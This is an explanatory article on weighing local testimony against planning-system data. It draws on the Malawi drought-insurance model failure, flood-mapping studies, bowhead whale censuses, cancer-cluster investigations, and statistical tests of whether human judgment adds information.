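# How AI planning systems should handle local testimony that contradicts their data

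## What does it mean for local testimony to contradict a planning system's data?

A planning system is software that uses data and models to recommend or make decisions about land, infrastructure, services, aid or hazards. It relies on what someone has measured, recorded or assumed about a place. Local testimony is what people who live or work there report about its conditions. It can be a complaint, an interview, a refusal to sign a form, or marks on a base map in participatory GIS, a family of mapping methods that let local people draw what they know. When testimony contradicts the system's data, either one or both are wrong, or they describe different things.

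Such a disagreement was unusually well documented during Malawi's 2015/16 drought, when one estimate of the number of people affected was in the millions and the other was about twenty thousand.

### The Malawi drought insurance case

The African Union set up African Risk Capacity in 2012. Its insurance company sells governments drought cover that pays out based on a model's output rather than a count of losses. Insurers call this parametric insurance, and its main attraction is speed, since nobody has to wait for a damage assessment. The model, Africa RiskView, is a chain of formulas that first uses satellite rainfall estimates to work out, ten days at a time, whether a reference crop got the water it needed. Where the crop fell short, the model uses stored figures on the population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought affected and what helping them would cost. Malawi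 paid a premium of 4.7 million US dollars for the season, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid. The policy would pay up to 30 million dollars if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected and that the response would cost more than 58.58 million dollars.

The rains came late and then stopped for long stretches. The fullest account of what followed is e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which a consortium of consultants wrote for the British government. At mid-season the model's estimate was 4 million people affected. After several weeks of heavy rain, the estimate fell to about 20,000. (Reeves gives the figure as 20,594, all in two central districts, although field studies found the south worst hit.) In April 2016 the insurer's coordinator in the Malawian government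 and other members of the national technical group refused to sign the end-of-season report because it did not match the ruined crops they could see. The president declared a state of emergency the same month. In May a national assessment committee, working with UN agencies, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food assistance.

As part of the insurer's investigation, a joint team visited three districts in April and May. A consultant from an agricultural research center in Lilongwe then studied five districts and ran a countrywide survey in August and September. In a statement of 14 November, African Risk Capacity (2016) reported that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges. The error came from the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, when they had moved in recent years toward maize that takes 90. A shorter season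 leaves less time for late rain to make up for a dry spell, and the dry spells of 2015/16 came at a bad time for the faster crop. Correcting the crop assumption raised the estimate from about 20,000 people to about 2 million. The insurer issued an amended policy, which triggered a payout of about 8.1 million dollars.

The insurance payout arrived in January 2017. Malawi's plan for using it had assumed payment in May 2016, so that food distribution could start by August. Reeves argues that the delay destroyed much of the payout's value. The payout was also small compared with the estimated response cost of 395 million dollars. Reeves blames the procedure as much as the model, because the insurer had no set process for reviewing a decision not to pay, which it confirmed to ActionAid, and no reserve fund for droughts that the model plainly missed.

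VOA's *Drought Insurance 'An Experiment That Failed' in Malawi* reported that the insurer, African Risk Capacity, rejected ActionAid's findings. The insurer had called the model's engine "a robust modelling platform" in its November statement. In a later review of lessons learned, African Risk Capacity (2021) maintained that the model "performed as it was designed to" and captured the drought correctly once it had accurate data.

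That defense holds only if the type of maize explains the gap, and the evaluators could not confirm that it does. In a report the insurer did not publish, the consultant found that low yields "were widespread for both short and long term maturing varieties", as e-Pact quotes it. In the survey, 53 percent of farmers said that high temperatures had made the dry spells worse, and the model did not account for that season's heat. Its crop cycle was also an average over three common types of maize, including hybrids. However, Bavandi (2017) varied the model's inputs one at a time in a World Bank note, *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness*, and found that the length of the crop cycle was the most influential input for Malawi, so correcting it alone could plausibly have changed the model's result a lot. The evaluators concluded that the type of maize was a significant contributor but found no single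 explanation fully satisfactory, which seems about right.

Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season but later rejoined. It received $14.2 million for a drought in 2022 (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, 2024) and about $3.4 million in July 2025 (The Southern African Times, *Malawi Receives US$3.3 Million Insurance Payout from ARC to Address Drought Impacts*, 2025). Mismatches between the model and conditions on the ground still delay payouts across the scheme. Oxford Policy Management (2025) found that the insurer's drought payouts from 2020 to 2023 took a median of 116 days, against a target of 30. Excluding countries where such a mismatch arose, the median was 68 days. Ward and colleagues want a standard, faster procedure for these cases and an outside review of the drought model.

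### Five kinds of contradiction

Testimony and data can conflict for at least five different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. "The data were wrong" is therefore too coarse a description of what happened in Malawi.

In the simplest case, local testimony contradicts the data because a measurement is wrong. A gauge sticks, a satellite misjudges rain under cloud, or a clerk enters the wrong figure. The insurer ruled this out by comparing the satellite estimates with the gauges. That offers some reassurance, but Malawian officials told Reeves that the gauge network itself needed upgrading. They also said they had originally wanted to use the gauges, but were offered a choice between three satellite products. The choice of product matters. When Bavandi swapped one satellite rainfall series for another, Malawi's estimated costs moved more than they did for most other changes.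 Measuring again with a better instrument would settle this kind of dispute, at least in principle.

Data can also be correct when someone records them and false by the time a system uses them, as with the maize figure. Farmers knew what they had planted. e-Pact notes that the government, expecting a dry El Niño year, had advised them to plant short-cycle maize and had given such seed to about 1.8 million people. The state that had helped to set up the model therefore already had the information. Similarly, two of the three countries that Oxford Policy Management studied in depth chose aid recipients using social registries that were out of date. A fresh measurement of the rain would not have exposed either problem, so somebody has to check when each stored value was last true.

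A wrong assumption inside the model is harder to find, because the output can be wrong even when every input is accurate and current. Africa RiskView used a fixed figure for the water that soil and crops lose to the air, so it did not account for the extra drying in an unusually hot season. It assumed that farmers would sow as soon as 20 millimeters of rain had fallen in ten days, even if a dry spell came straight after. It also compared each season with the median of the previous five, and Reeves points out that because most of those had been poor, only two districts counted as drier than normal. Running more data through the same formulas would have reproduced the same errors. The farmers who blamed the heat were reporting on a variable missing from the model, and learning of such gaps is perhaps the most useful thing a modeler can get from testimony.

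Stale data and a bad assumption are not always easy to tell apart. In 2016 the insurer described the maize problem as a mistaken "crop assumption", but in a later review it described the problem as out-of-date information on farming. Calling the inputs stale shifts blame toward the national team that helped to supply them, while calling the assumption bad shifts it toward the people who designed the model and approved its settings. e-Pact concluded that the government and the insurer shared the responsibility.

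Local testimony can also contradict a system's data because the two describe different scales. Before it joined African Risk Capacity, Malawi had bought drought cover that paid on a national average index. Reeves reports that this four-year scheme never paid, despite droughts, because good rain in one part of the country always kept the average above the threshold. The index could have been accurate, and a farmer in a dry district who disputed it would also have been right. The same thing happens in a city when one cell of a flood model covers both a raised road and the low yards behind it. Timescale matters too, since a ten-day rainfall total can hide a dry week. The mismatch can be resolved with finer data or a more modest claim. Kenya obtained two separate sub-national policies from the insurer. Malawian officials said they had asked for regional cover too, and the insurer recalls that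 the matter came up without much discussion.

Measurement cannot resolve the last kind of contradiction. After the correction, the model's figure was about 2 million people, while the national committee had by then raised its own from 6.5 million to 6.7 million. Some of that gap is probably further modeling error, as Reeves suspects, and some comes from different definitions of "affected". The model counted only people whose own livelihoods are sensitive to drought. African Risk Capacity acknowledges that this left out people who suffer indirectly, for instance because a poor harvest raises the price of food. The committee counted everyone who would be unable to meet their food needs, whatever the cause. In May 2016 maize cost over 60 percent more than its three-year average for the time of year. Whether a town family that could no longer afford it was a victim of the drought depends on what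 the insurance is for. A system that treats such a dispute as a factual error will search for better data when it needs a decision about whom the insurance should cover.

Real cases mix these. In a closed presentation that Reeves obtained, the insurer's staff called Malawi a "perfect storm", in which inaccuracies that usually cancel out had all skewed the result in the same direction.

Testimony can be wrong in the same five ways. A resident can misjudge the depth of the water, describe a street as it was before the new drain, blame the wrong cause, generalize from one yard to a district, or use "flood" for what an engineer would call ponding. In Malawi, the people on the ground were largely right, but the case is well known partly for that reason, so it doesn't show how often such people are right in general.

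### Planning systems in 2026

Africa RiskView is a predictive model, which turns measurements into an estimate of risk or need. Predictive models are the oldest type of planning system still in wide use, and developers are still building new ones. The same insurer now has a flood model too. The Intra-ACP DRR Programme, a disaster-risk program for African, Caribbean and Pacific states, reports that the developers adapted this model to local contexts in pilot countries and that Madagascar became the first country to secure flood insurance with it, for the 2026 wet season.

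Geospatial tools combine maps and satellite images with machine learning. *AI is helping design cities. How should urban planners proceed?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports that planners are increasingly exploring AI for preventing floods, drawing future neighborhoods and communicating with the public. The article describes a review in which Northeastern University professors Esteban Moro and Ryan Wang examined more than 100 studies.

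The newest family consists of agents in which a large language model plans steps, calls other software and acts on the results. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) traces their history. Rule-based systems for choosing sites and timing traffic lights appeared in the 1980s. From about 2015, researchers trained systems by trial and error in simulation to place charging stations or lay out neighborhoods. Language-model agents followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022. One of them, PlanGPT, draws on local databases to help draft policy and evaluate zoning. These agents can read sensor feeds, retrieve regulations and converse with officials and residents, and they can take in a public comment or hearing transcript as easily as a zoning code.

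A language model holds information in two places, and the difference matters whenever a person contradicts it. Its weights, which are internal numerical settings, store the broad knowledge it learned in training by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. Its context window, the text it can process at once, holds what arrives at the time of use, including the user's message, the earlier conversation and any attached files. Many systems also search a document store and add the relevant passages to the context window, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation.

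Suppose a resident writes to a city's planning agent that the culvert on a certain road has collapsed. The comment may conflict with other information supplied to the model, such as last year's inspection report, or with something the model learned about the town in training. The model can compare the comment with the report, which probably has a date. Knowledge from training usually has no date or source that anyone can inspect, so an outdated fact is difficult to catch. If the model changes its answer because of the comment, this is in-context updating. The model's weights don't change, and the new answer lasts only as long as the comment remains in the context window or in stored memory.

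A language-model agent has nearly the opposite problem to Africa RiskView's. That drought model had no input for a farmer's statement, and correcting the type of maize it assumed took field visits, two studies and about seven months. A language-model agent can accept the farmer's statement immediately, but no written formula sets how much the statement should count against the satellite data.

### Ground truth, prior, posterior and calibration

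Judging whether a system gave testimony the right weight takes a few terms from statistics.

Ground truth is the actual state of affairs or, since nobody has direct access to that, the best independent check on it. In Malawi, the household survey and the national food assessment served as ground truth, though both were imperfect and they measured different things. The insurer, African Risk Capacity, compares the model's estimates with information from the ground in end-of-season reports, such as its *Africa RiskView End of Season Report* (2021) for Malawi, but e-Pact found in 2017 that this check came only after the payout decision. A model's results can also be stable and still be wrong. Bavandi distinguishes precision (how stable the results are) from accuracy (how close they are to what happened), and tested only precision.

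A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterward. In early April 2016, an official who trusted the model might have given a prior of, say, one in twenty to the claim that the drought had affected more than 1.39 million Malawians. Then the technical group refused to sign, and the official's new, higher probability is the posterior. The size of the increase should depend on how often such groups refuse when the model is right and how often they refuse when it is wrong. When the results of the field visits arrive in May, April's posterior becomes the new prior.

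A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. About 70 percent of the claims it gives a 70 percent chance should prove correct. A forecaster can meet this standard without ever telling a good season from a bad one. Malawi's policy was meant to pay about once in five years, so a forecaster who announced a 20 percent chance of a payout every year could be perfectly calibrated. One failure can't show that a system is badly calibrated, because things with a probability of one in twenty do happen. Judging calibration takes a long record, and drought records are short. The one that Bavandi used for Malawi ran from 1984 to 2016, long enough for a one-in-five-year drought to occur six or seven times.

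## How accurate is local knowledge when it is checked?

Few studies have checked the accuracy of local testimony. Much of this research concerns floods, because researchers can compare a flood map drawn by residents with an official one. Many of these studies measure how closely residents agree with a model, which doesn't show whether the residents are right.

### How participatory GIS works

A geographic information system (GIS) is software that stores maps as layers and lets users overlay them. Participatory GIS developed in the 1990s, when geographers and planners tried to open these systems to people without technical training. In the 1960s, researchers were already asking city dwellers to sketch their surroundings from memory on blank paper, but these sketches are hard to line up with real streets.

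A participatory GIS study starts with a base map. In Newport Beach, an affluent Californian city on low ground beside an estuary, Cheung, Houston and colleagues (2016) gave participants a tablet with a map of the main roads and landmarks, which they could enlarge as they drew (*Integrating resident digital sketch maps with expert knowledge to assess spatial knowledge*). For *Empowering local leaders in flood inundation mapping in Bagelen, Purworejo, Central Java*, Purwitaningsih, Sartohadi and colleagues (2022) printed aerial photographs with contour lines at a scale of 1:5,000, so a centimeter on the sheet was 50 meters on the ground.

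The researchers then have to decide whom to ask. In Newport Beach they went door to door, and fewer than one household in ten took part. They used quotas to include people from both inside and outside the official flood zones, and recruited 214 participants. Overheated tablets, crashed programs and data-entry errors cut that to 166. In Java the researchers asked the heads of 22 subvillages that flood every year, assuming that these leaders knew the area best. The Californian study is therefore closer to a test of ordinary residents, while the Javanese study is closer to a test of the people a careful official would ask first.

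Participants outline the areas that flood, and an interviewer may also ask how deep the water gets and how long it stays. A tablet stores the outline directly, but somebody has to trace a paper sketch into the GIS and attach the answers to it. The software can then overlay all the sketches and show what share of participants marked each spot. For example, more than half of the Newport Beach sketches included the southern part of Balboa Island, while fewer than a quarter included the northern end of the peninsula. Combining sketches reduces the effect of one person's drawing mistake, but not of a mistake that everybody shares.

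The last step is to compare the resident's map with another map. Cheung and colleagues divide the ground into areas marked by both the resident and the model (A), only the model (a "sketch miss", SM) and only the resident (a "model miss", MM). Their main index is A / (A + SM + MM), the shared area as a fraction of all the area that either one marked. Suppose a model marks ten blocks as flooded and a resident marks eight, including four of the model's ten. The resident has marked 40 percent of the model's area, and the model has marked 50 percent of the resident's. The index is 4 out of 14, or 0.29. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps, and it is low both when a resident marks only one area that is almost sure to flood and when a resident marks the whole town.

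### Residents compared with models

The average overlap in Newport Beach was low, at 0.24 with the official Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) map and 0.17 with FloodRISE, a hydrodynamic model that simulates how water moves through the streets and around flood walls.

These numbers can't be read simply as scores for the residents' accuracy, because the two models also disagree with each other. FEMA's map shows all of Balboa Island flooding, while FloodRISE shows flooding on only part of its western side. The islanders' sketches had an average overlap of 0.34 with FEMA's map and 0.18 with FloodRISE. Cheung and colleagues therefore treated neither the models nor the sketches as the standard.

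Graduates and homeowners agreed more with FEMA than other residents did, but previous experience of flooding and years at the address made no significant difference. These results would count against the idea that people learn about floods by living with them if the models were the truth, but agreement with FEMA may have other causes. Sellers disclose FEMA's designations when a property changes hands, so some homeowners may have been reproducing a map they had seen. When residents were compared with FloodRISE, which had no such role in house sales, the homeowners' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The models also show a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, whereas the researchers asked for areas "prone to flooding". A resident who marks a corner that fills with water every winter has answered the researchers' question, even if the models don't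 show flooding there.

Bullen and Miles (2024) got a more favorable result in *Exploring local perspectives on flood risk*. They found that residents of Reading, an English town, had a "surprisingly accurate" understanding of the flood zones. Accuracy here again means agreement with modeled zones. Bullen and Miles suspected that mismatches came from the way the maps represented the zones, but they also raised doubts about the numerical models.

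Researchers in Eberbach, a German town where the river Neckar floods regularly, asked 80 people to mark the areas at risk on paper maps. Half of the participants were in the flood-prone center and half in a district that the river does not reach. The most frequently marked spots matched the regularly flooded areas on the state's map. The researchers compared the maps by eye and did not calculate the overlap, because the drawings show perceived risk and the state's map shows modeled probability. Eberbach also has flood levels marked on buildings around the town, so its residents have had more help than most people in learning where it floods.

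Londoners did much worse on a harder question. Russell and Khosa (2026), in *How well are Londoners prepared for flooding?*, compared 183 people's beliefs about the flood risk at home with the official modeled probability, using four bands from "very low" to "high". Only 25.7 percent chose the right band. Russell and Khosa report that 54.6 percent guessed too high and 19.7 percent too low, but the second figure seems to include the 30 or so people who answered "unsure". It amounts to 36 people, and only 16 could have guessed too low. The other 167 lived in the lowest band, where any wrong guess is too high. That band means less than one flood in a thousand years, which nobody can learn to tell from one in five hundred by living in a house. All five people whose homes were in the top two bands guessed too low, which is worrying, although the sample is very small.

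*Mapping Where Rivers Meet People* (Bezanson, 2025) used residents' reports to check the official flood map in Ludlow and Cavendish, two small Vermont towns that flooded severely in July 2023. Residents marked 98 points where they had seen flooding, and 44 of those points lay outside every FEMA flood zone. The map did well along the main river and badly along the brooks that feed it. The federal survey that normally maps such floods afterward had not yet mapped this one, so there was no independent record to check the reports or the map against. It seems unlikely, though, that many residents were wrong about having seen water in a particular road a year or two earlier. A point outside the zones isn't necessarily an error in the map, because FEMA's zones show where rivers overflow their banks, and some of the damage came from blocked culverts and seepage. Residents marked only places that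 flooded, so their points don't show how much of FEMA's zone stayed dry.

### Residents compared with ground truth

The study in Java checked local testimony about one thing, the depth of the water. The 22 leaders gave a maximum depth for each of 64 areas in the worst recent flood, and the researchers then looked for the marks the water had left on house walls. They found at least one mark in 34 areas. Purwitaningsih and colleagues scored the leader's figure as matching the marks in 26 of those 34, or about three quarters.

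The scoring counted a leader's estimate as a miss only if it was too low. In 10 of the 26 matches, every mark was lower than the depth the leader had given. One leader said 1 to 1.5 meters where the marks were at 50 and 55 centimeters. There is a case for counting these as matches, because the leaders were describing the deepest water in the area and the surviving marks may come from shallower spots. All eight misses were underestimates. In the largest, the leader had said less than 2 meters and a mark was at 3.39 meters.

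Purwitaningsih and colleagues attribute the errors to the leaders having to give estimates in meters when they mostly thought in terms of ankles, knees, waists and windowsills. That is plausible, but the published comparison includes only the estimates in meters, so it can't show how accurate the original descriptions were. The ground truth also relied on testimony, since the owner of each house told the researchers which mark came from the largest flood.

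Nobody checked the leaders' outlines of the flood against where the water stopped. Purwitaningsih and colleagues treat the outlines as reliable because the base map was accurate and the leaders had lived there for a long time. But an accurate base map only ensures that a line is where the leader meant to draw it, not that the flood stopped there.

Cheung and colleagues summarize two less encouraging studies of flood outlines. One compared sketches by 90 people in Iceland with the areas that past floods had covered, and found that they knew the boundaries very poorly. The other compared sketches by 305 people in Ireland with the extent of a major past flood and found significant deviations. These results suggest that people can live beside a floodplain without knowing where its edge is. They deserve more weight than the overlap scores from Newport Beach because the reference maps show where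 the water actually went.

### The bowhead whale counts

The best-known case in wildlife science of local knowledge being proved right comes from northern Alaska, where Iñupiat crews hunt bowhead whales from the sea ice. The size of the whale population matters directly to the crews because, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International survey counts bowhead and beluga whales*, the International Whaling Commission uses survey data to set limits on the hunt.

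The early counts relied on eyesight. *Ice‐Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978‐1983* (Krogman, Rugh and colleagues, 1989) describes how observers stood at the seaward edge of the ice attached to the shore and counted whales as they swam north in spring. Researchers estimated the population from those counts. Hunters said that the survey missed whales traveling under the ice. They were disputing an assumption about how many whales pass unseen, not the sightings themselves, and the observers would not have discovered that mistake by watching more carefully.

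Underwater microphones can pick up and locate migrating bowheads that nobody on the ice can see, because the whales call a great deal as they travel. North Slope Borough's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census* lists acoustic studies of the 1985 and 1986 migrations and a 1990 population estimate that combined acoustic locations with the visual count. Field researchers also learned how the whales breathe in ice-covered water. A whale pushes up against ice as much as 18 centimeters thick until the ice cracks into a hummock, and then breathes inside the hummock. Observers a few hundred meters away sometimes heard the blow without seeing the animal.

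Kate Stafford, an acoustics researcher who has worked on the last five bowhead censuses, says in KTOO's *Scientists and Inupiaq hunters count bowhead whales* (2025) that the combined methods confirm "what Native whalers have always known": whales travel through heavy ice, at all hours and sometimes far offshore.

The hunters were right about other things too. Biologists had thought that bowheads reached Barrow in September on their way back from Canadian waters, while whalers said that some stayed near Barrow all summer. North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice* reports that surveys from aircraft and ships confirmed the whalers' account. Whalers also described the spring migration as three "schools". Scientists later used aerial photographs to distinguish the groups by size and sex, with mostly young whales first and mainly mature females last. Craig George, a retired biologist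 for the borough, told the Anchorage Daily News (2022) that whaling captains had taught the scientists where and when to count, and that the census from the ice would have been impossible without them.

This is strong evidence, because the instruments were independent of the hunters, who had an obvious stake in a higher count. But it only tests a particular kind of claim, about how whales behave in a place the hunters watch closely every spring. The hunters knew that the survey missed whales, but working out how many whales there were still took microphones and statistics.

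### Community-reported cancer clusters

Residents who notice several cancers on one street and suspect a nearby factory are also saying that the official data have missed something. Health agencies hear this often enough to have procedures for it. *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports a survey in which 53 percent of health agencies estimated that they received one to five inquiries a year about excess cancer from 2013 to 2019, and another 23 percent estimated six to ten.

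Investigations of suspected cancer clusters have rarely confirmed what people feared. Between 1961 and 1982 the CDC investigated 108 reported clusters, hoping to find a virus that causes cancer, and identified no clear cause. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012), the main later review, covers two decades of state and federal investigations. According to the National Cancer Institute's summary of the review in *Cancer Clusters*, investigators confirmed a raised cancer rate in 72 of more than 560 suspected clusters, or about one in eight. They linked three of those 72 to a possible exposure and found a clear cause for one.

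A cancer cluster report combines several claims that differ greatly in how accurate they prove to be. A resident can know firsthand that certain neighbors have cancer. The claim that there are more cases than expected is about a rate, which depends on the number, ages and histories of people the resident has mostly never met. The claim that the factory is responsible is about a cause that may have acted years before anybody fell ill. The one-in-eight figure concerns only the claim about the rate.

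Chance can make that middle claim misleading. If the expected number of cases of some cancer is four per decade in each of 10,000 neighborhoods, and cases fall at random, about 80 neighborhoods will have ten or more. People in those 80 would be counting correctly and would have good reason to be alarmed, but there would be no local cause to find.

Investigators can also miss a real excess because the numbers are small. Suppose a chemical has doubled the risk in one neighborhood, raising the expected number of cases from four to eight. The chance of seeing at least ten cases is only about 28 percent, so an investigator who requires ten before calling it an excess will usually miss the problem. An unconfirmed cluster may therefore still be real. The reviews show that a suspicion of this kind, taken alone, has seldom led to an established cause, but they can't show that seven reports in eight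 were false.

### What predicts accuracy

These cases are too different for a single figure on how accurate local people are. They do suggest which reports deserve more trust.

Local knowledge seems to be most accurate when people have observed something directly and repeatedly. Whaling crews see the migration every spring, and Javanese subvillage heads see a flood every year. In Newport Beach, however, experience of flooding made no difference to whether people agreed with the models. The models there described a rare flood that few participants can have seen, so we probably can't infer much from this result about floods that people have watched. It is still a reason not to trust someone more merely because they have lived in a place for a long time.

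Accuracy also depends on whether people can see what they are describing and how recently they saw it. Cheung and colleagues cite a study in which people mapped native vegetation with an error rate of only about 6 percent against official land-cover data. Plants are easy to observe, and a flood in the road outside a year ago is nearly as good a subject for testimony. The way an interviewer asks a question can also introduce errors into a sound observation. If the Javanese leaders' errors came from converting knee and windowsill heights into meters, it would have been better to record "up to the windowsill" and measure the windowsill.

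Spatial scale also matters. In Santiago de Chile, where heavy rain floods only some streets, researchers gave people a map of the whole municipality and a map of the neighborhood. On the municipal map, people marked mostly main roads. On the neighborhood map, residents marked a few streets, all of which matched trouble spots on the municipality's list, while passers-by marked a much wider area. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because municipal staff had compiled their list partly from conversations with residents. Still, the contrast between the two maps fits the other findings, in that people know their own street but are more likely to guess when asked about the whole town.

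Reports are weaker when they go beyond what one person could have observed. Claims about causes are the clearest example, as the cancer reviews show, but they can still be useful. Malawi's farmers blamed the heat, which was missing from the drought model. Claims about rare events are another example, as in London.

Local knowledge may also be unreliable about long-run trends, though the evidence is slight. An undergraduate project at the University of Reading compared residents' impressions in two English river catchments, the Loddon and the Pang, with 30 years of river data. About half of the respondents in each catchment (55 percent and 46 percent) thought that floods had become more frequent, but the gauges showed no such trend in either. Floods on the Pang had grown larger since 2000, but only 34 percent of respondents there thought so, compared with 49 percent along the Loddon, where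 flood size showed no trend. The project used online questionnaires and had no data on floods from heavy rain or rising groundwater, which some respondents may have had in mind.

This pattern is an inference from scattered studies, since no study here varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. It also has more to do with the type of claim than with the person making it. The same resident can describe flooding in their yard very accurately but be a poor judge of whether floods are getting worse.

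### Why famous vindications give no base rate

The base rate here is the share of local reports of a given kind that turn out to be true. Readers would probably estimate it as very high if they had read only about the bowheads, and low if they had read only about the cancer clusters.

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often local knowledge is accurate because people retell them for their outcome. Suppose residents and officials disagree 1,000 times, and the residents are right 100 times. If half of the cases in which residents were right become famous, along with 1 percent of those in which they were wrong, there will be 50 famous vindications and 9 famous mistakes. Residents would be right in 85 percent of the famous cases but only 10 percent of all disputes. If they had been right in half of all disputes, they would be right in 98 percent of the famous cases. A collection of vindications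 would look much the same whether residents were right 10 percent or 50 percent of the time. The borough's account of the whale research has this problem on a smaller scale, since it describes claims that surveys confirmed but gives no count of claims that failed.

The cancer reviews are better in this respect because investigators wrote up the suspected clusters that came to nothing as well as the ones that didn't, so the reviewers could count both and calculate a rate. But that rate applies only to suspected cancer clusters, which combine nearly everything that makes testimony unreliable. Using it to judge a report of a collapsed culvert would be as careless as using the whalers' record to judge a suspected cluster.

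Nobody has an accuracy rate for most of the reports that a planning system receives. In *Closing the Climate Gap*, Lieberknecht, Carlson and colleagues (2024) reviewed how planners in North America have used local knowledge to adapt to climate change. They knew of no study that had evaluated local knowledge by comparing the outcomes of plans. To learn how often reports of blocked culverts are accurate, a city would have to send someone to check a random sample of them, including reports its engineers thought were nonsense.

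## Does local testimony add anything once the data are in?

In a 1954 book comparing clinicians' judgment with statistical prediction, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Given his age, academic field and introversion score, the formula calculates a 90 percent chance that he will. An observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the prediction, however good the formula's record, because the formula has no input for broken legs.

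The broken-leg case is persuasive partly because it is so easy to judge. A broken leg is hard to mistake, almost guarantees an evening at home, and is too rare for anyone to have built it into the formula. Most exceptions people propose are weaker. The professor may have looked tired at lunch, but an observer who acted on such hints would also override the formula on many nights when he went out as usual. Meehl warned that clinicians see far too many "broken legs". People allowed to override a formula whenever a case looks special tend to find too many special cases, and can end up less accurate than the formula alone.

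The cinema case depends on whether the observer adds anything to the data, which is separate from how accurate the observer is. Someone who is often wrong can still add a great deal, while a Newport Beach resident who had memorized the official flood map would be exactly as accurate as the map and add nothing to it.

### A test for added information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical test of whether human judgment adds information that the data lack. The test pairs cases with identical data, which no algorithm using only those data could tell apart, and checks whether a person's judgment still predicts which one turns out badly.

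Suppose a city has 40 culverts of the same age, material and inspection grade, and eight of them are blocked. A model with only those three facts must make the same prediction for all 40. Its most accurate prediction is that each one is clear, which is right for 32 of them, or 80 percent. A maintenance worker who drives these roads thinks that 20 are blocked. Seven of those 20 are blocked, and so is one of the 20 that the worker thinks are clear. The worker is therefore right about 26 culverts, or 65 percent, and the city would ignore the worker if it considered only accuracy.

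Now suppose the culverts are sorted into 20 pairs, each with one that the worker called blocked and one that the worker called clear. In 12 pairs, neither culvert is blocked. Those pairs can't be used to test the worker's judgment, because the worker makes one mistake whichever culvert they call blocked. In the other eight pairs, one culvert is blocked, and the worker picked the right one seven times. Someone guessing would do at least that well only about 3.5 percent of the time (9 in 256), so the worker probably knows something that isn't in the data.

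That knowledge is useful despite the worker's poor accuracy. A culvert the worker called blocked has a 35 percent chance of being blocked, compared with 5 percent for one the worker called clear. A crew with time to inspect 20 culverts would find seven of the eight blockages by following the worker's list, but only about four by choosing at random, and the model offers no better way to choose.

In the general version, X stands for the data, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the person's judgment. The null hypothesis is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X, meaning that once the data are known, the judgment doesn't change the odds of the outcome. A computer randomly swaps the two judgments within each pair, counts the errors, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the person's real judgments have fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the null hypothesis looks doubtful.

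Alur and colleagues also show why someone with extra information can still lose to an algorithm. Suppose the outcome is X + U + noise, where only the person can see U. The algorithm estimates the effect of X precisely. The person registers only whether X and U are each high or low, and adds some noise of their own. The algorithm can then be much more accurate on average, even without U.

Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 people who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine characteristics such as blood pressure and pulse. Doctors' decisions to admit or discharge proved right for 55 percent of patients, while the most accurate cutoff on the score was right for 79 percent. But in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors'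 decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only 2. Doctors can learn things the score leaves out, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners.

Comparing accuracy is also a little unfair to the doctors. They admitted 86 percent of patients and caught 99 percent of those who went on to need urgent treatment, return to the hospital or die. The most accurate cutoff would have sent home 27 percent of that group. Doctors who would rather admit several healthy people than send home one who is in danger are not trying to maximize accuracy. The test result doesn't depend on how anyone weighs the two kinds of mistake.

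A positive result shows that people are using something outside the chosen inputs, but people may not be the only source of it. If the doctors were relying on another line in the medical record, the hospital could add that line to the score. The test also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. And it needs outcomes for both cases in a pair, so a city that inspects only the culverts people complain about can't run it.

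Few cases match exactly when a model has many inputs. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extends the idea to groups of cases that "look the same" to a whole class of algorithms, and uses human judgment selectively within those groups. It found that even where algorithms did better on average, people could improve predictions on some cases, and that a planner could identify those cases in advance. A city might learn, for instance, that its road crews improve predictions a lot for rural culverts but not at all for culverts with water-level sensors.

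### Neighbors and poverty scores

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in Indonesia that compared local testimony directly with a data-driven score. The government was giving poor households a one-time payment of about three dollars, and most poor people there have no income records that officials can check. The researchers randomly assigned 640 neighborhoods, averaging 54 households each, to three ways of choosing who got the money.

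In 209 neighborhoods, officials used a proxy means test, which predicted each household's spending from 49 indicators that are easier to observe, such as roof type, motorbike ownership, and the schooling of the head of the household. In 214 others, residents ranked every household at a public meeting. A facilitator hung a string to represent the range from poorest to best-off, and residents decided where on it to hang each household's card. The remaining 217 used a hybrid, in which residents ranked the households and officials then applied the test to those near the bottom. Alatas and colleagues took their ground truth from a survey of spending per person done shortly before, and set the poverty line at about two dollars a day, adjusted for local prices.

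The score put 30 percent of households on the wrong side of the line. The community ranking misplaced about 3 percentage points more, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Most of the extra mistakes involved households near the line. Among the very poor, the ranking did about as well as the score. Simulations of a typical aid program found no significant difference in how much each method would reduce poverty.

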